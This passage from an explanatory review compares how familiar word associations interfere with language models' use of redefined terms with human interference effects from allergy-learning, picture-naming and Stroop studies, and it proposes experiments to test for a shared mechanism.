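Refusals mattered little, since more than 98 percent of answers were valid and the pairing made no clear difference to that rate. Familiar associations affect some capable models more than others. Claude Sonnet 4 showed clear interference on careers, while GPT-5 showed almost none.

GPT-5 may still have the association, because it made so few mistakes that accuracy could not reveal a small effect, and the study did not measure probabilities. The study also had no neutral pairing, so Claude's 8.6 points may include help from the usual pairing as well as interference from the conflicting one. Cohen and Kincaid caution against treating these results as evidence of attitudes, and their design cannot show whether training, model architecture or something else caused the differences.

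### When people try to disregard what they know

A glossary can require a model to set aside a word's familiar meaning, and people may not fully succeed at similar tasks either. Greenaway and Livesey (2020), in *Can We Set Aside Previous Experience in a Familiar Causal Scenario?*, asked students to work out which foods caused a fictional patient's allergic reactions. Each meal combined two foods. Some meals contained one food that people strongly associate with allergies and one that they moderately associate with them. Others contained one moderately associated food and one rarely associated food.

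The researchers told half of the 124 students in the analysis to ignore what they knew about allergies and the other half to use it. Both groups learned the new relationships, predicting the patient's reactions with more than 90 percent accuracy by the end of training. The researchers then asked the students how likely each food was to cause a reaction and which reaction had followed it.

Students told to use their knowledge blamed the moderate foods less when they had appeared with a highly allergenic food. Students told to ignore their knowledge showed no such difference, so the instruction worked for these judgements. But both groups remembered the reactions less well for moderate foods that had appeared with highly allergenic ones, though the evidence for this memory effect was modest. The data favoured no difference between the groups by about five to one.

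Prior knowledge still affected some judgements. Even the students told to ignore it rated the highly allergenic foods themselves slightly higher than the rarely allergenic ones. The researchers could not assign foods to these categories at random, so other differences between the foods may have contributed.

The split between judgement and memory resembles Wang's finding that a model can prefer the defined answer even while the familiar word reduces the margin of that preference. In both cases, a more sensitive measure detects an effect that the final answer doesn't show. The causes may be quite different. Greenaway and Livesey tentatively suggest that the highly allergenic foods drew attention away from the others during learning, whereas a glossary prompt doesn't change a model's weights.

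### Interference without competition

Psychologists often explain interference as competition between possible responses, but Monsell, Taylor and Murphy treat it as only one component of the Stroop effect. Picture-naming research gives another reason to be cautious about this explanation. In *Similarity-induced interference or facilitation in language production reflects representation, not selection*, Oppenheim and Nozari (2024) had 60 students repeatedly name two pictures in a varying order. Naming a cow took about 9 milliseconds longer when the other picture was of the same kind, such as a bear, than when it was unrelated, such as a pen. A picture of something associated with cows, such as milk, caused no detectable delay.

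One explanation for the delay is that a speaker can say "cow" only when it is sufficiently more active than "bear". Another is that "cow" only has to reach a fixed level of activation, whatever its rivals are doing. Oppenheim and Nozari simulated both rules:

time without competition = log_b(τ / a)

time with competition = log_b(τ / (a − r))

Here a is the activation of the right word, r is the activation of its strongest rival, τ is the level needed for a response, and b is how fast activation grows. These times use invented activations, with τ = 1 and b = 1.01 as in the simulations:

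| | Right word | Rival | Time without competition | Time with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.05 | 10.6 | 16.3 |
| Weaker right word | 0.89 | 0.05 | 11.7 | 17.5 |
| Stronger rival | 0.90 | 0.06 | 10.6 | 17.5 |

Weakening the correct word causes a delay under both rules, so a delay alone does not prove competition. In the simulations, this weakening came from learning. Naming a bear strengthened the link from animal features to "bear" and weakened the link from those features to "cow", which made "cow" harder to retrieve the next time the cow appeared.

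The two rules produced qualitatively the same results in every simulation. The difference between bears and milk depended on how the network represented them. When associated words followed one another slightly more often in training, the network learned to carry some activation from one to the next. This offset the interference and, when the words followed one another more often still, produced a small benefit.

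The same caution applies to the margin between "forest" and "hospital", which falls whether "hospital" gains support or "forest" loses it. The probabilities cannot distinguish these two cases, because they always add up to one, so any gain for "hospital" must reduce the total probability of the other answers.

The simulations also fit the idea that opposites caused less interference than unrelated meanings in Wang's experiment because a word and its opposite often appear together. Testing this idea would require opposite and unrelated meanings that appear equally often with the original word.

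### Testing for a shared mechanism

Interference has some similar effects on the behaviour of people and models. A practised response can lower accuracy in both, and both often give that response by mistake. But the size of the effect varies far more between models than a single comparison with people would suggest, and small changes in wording can almost remove it.

No one has tested whether practice and attention cause interference in language models in the way Cohen and colleagues proposed. Wang found that stronger associations interfered slightly more, but the experiment compared existing associations instead of changing the amount of training. A closer test would measure interference at several stages of pretraining, using the same redefinitions and neutral controls each time. Researchers could then train the model on a new meaning and check for the reversal MacLeod and Dunbar found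 with shapes. With enough practice, the new meaning should begin to interfere with the old one.

Attention needs a separate test. If part of a model acts like a task unit, strengthening it should make the model rely more on any definition in the prompt, without favouring a particular answer. The same change should reduce interference whether the prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" or as "desert". If it reduces interference for only one definition, it has probably strengthened that answer instead of the model's attention to the definitions in the prompt.
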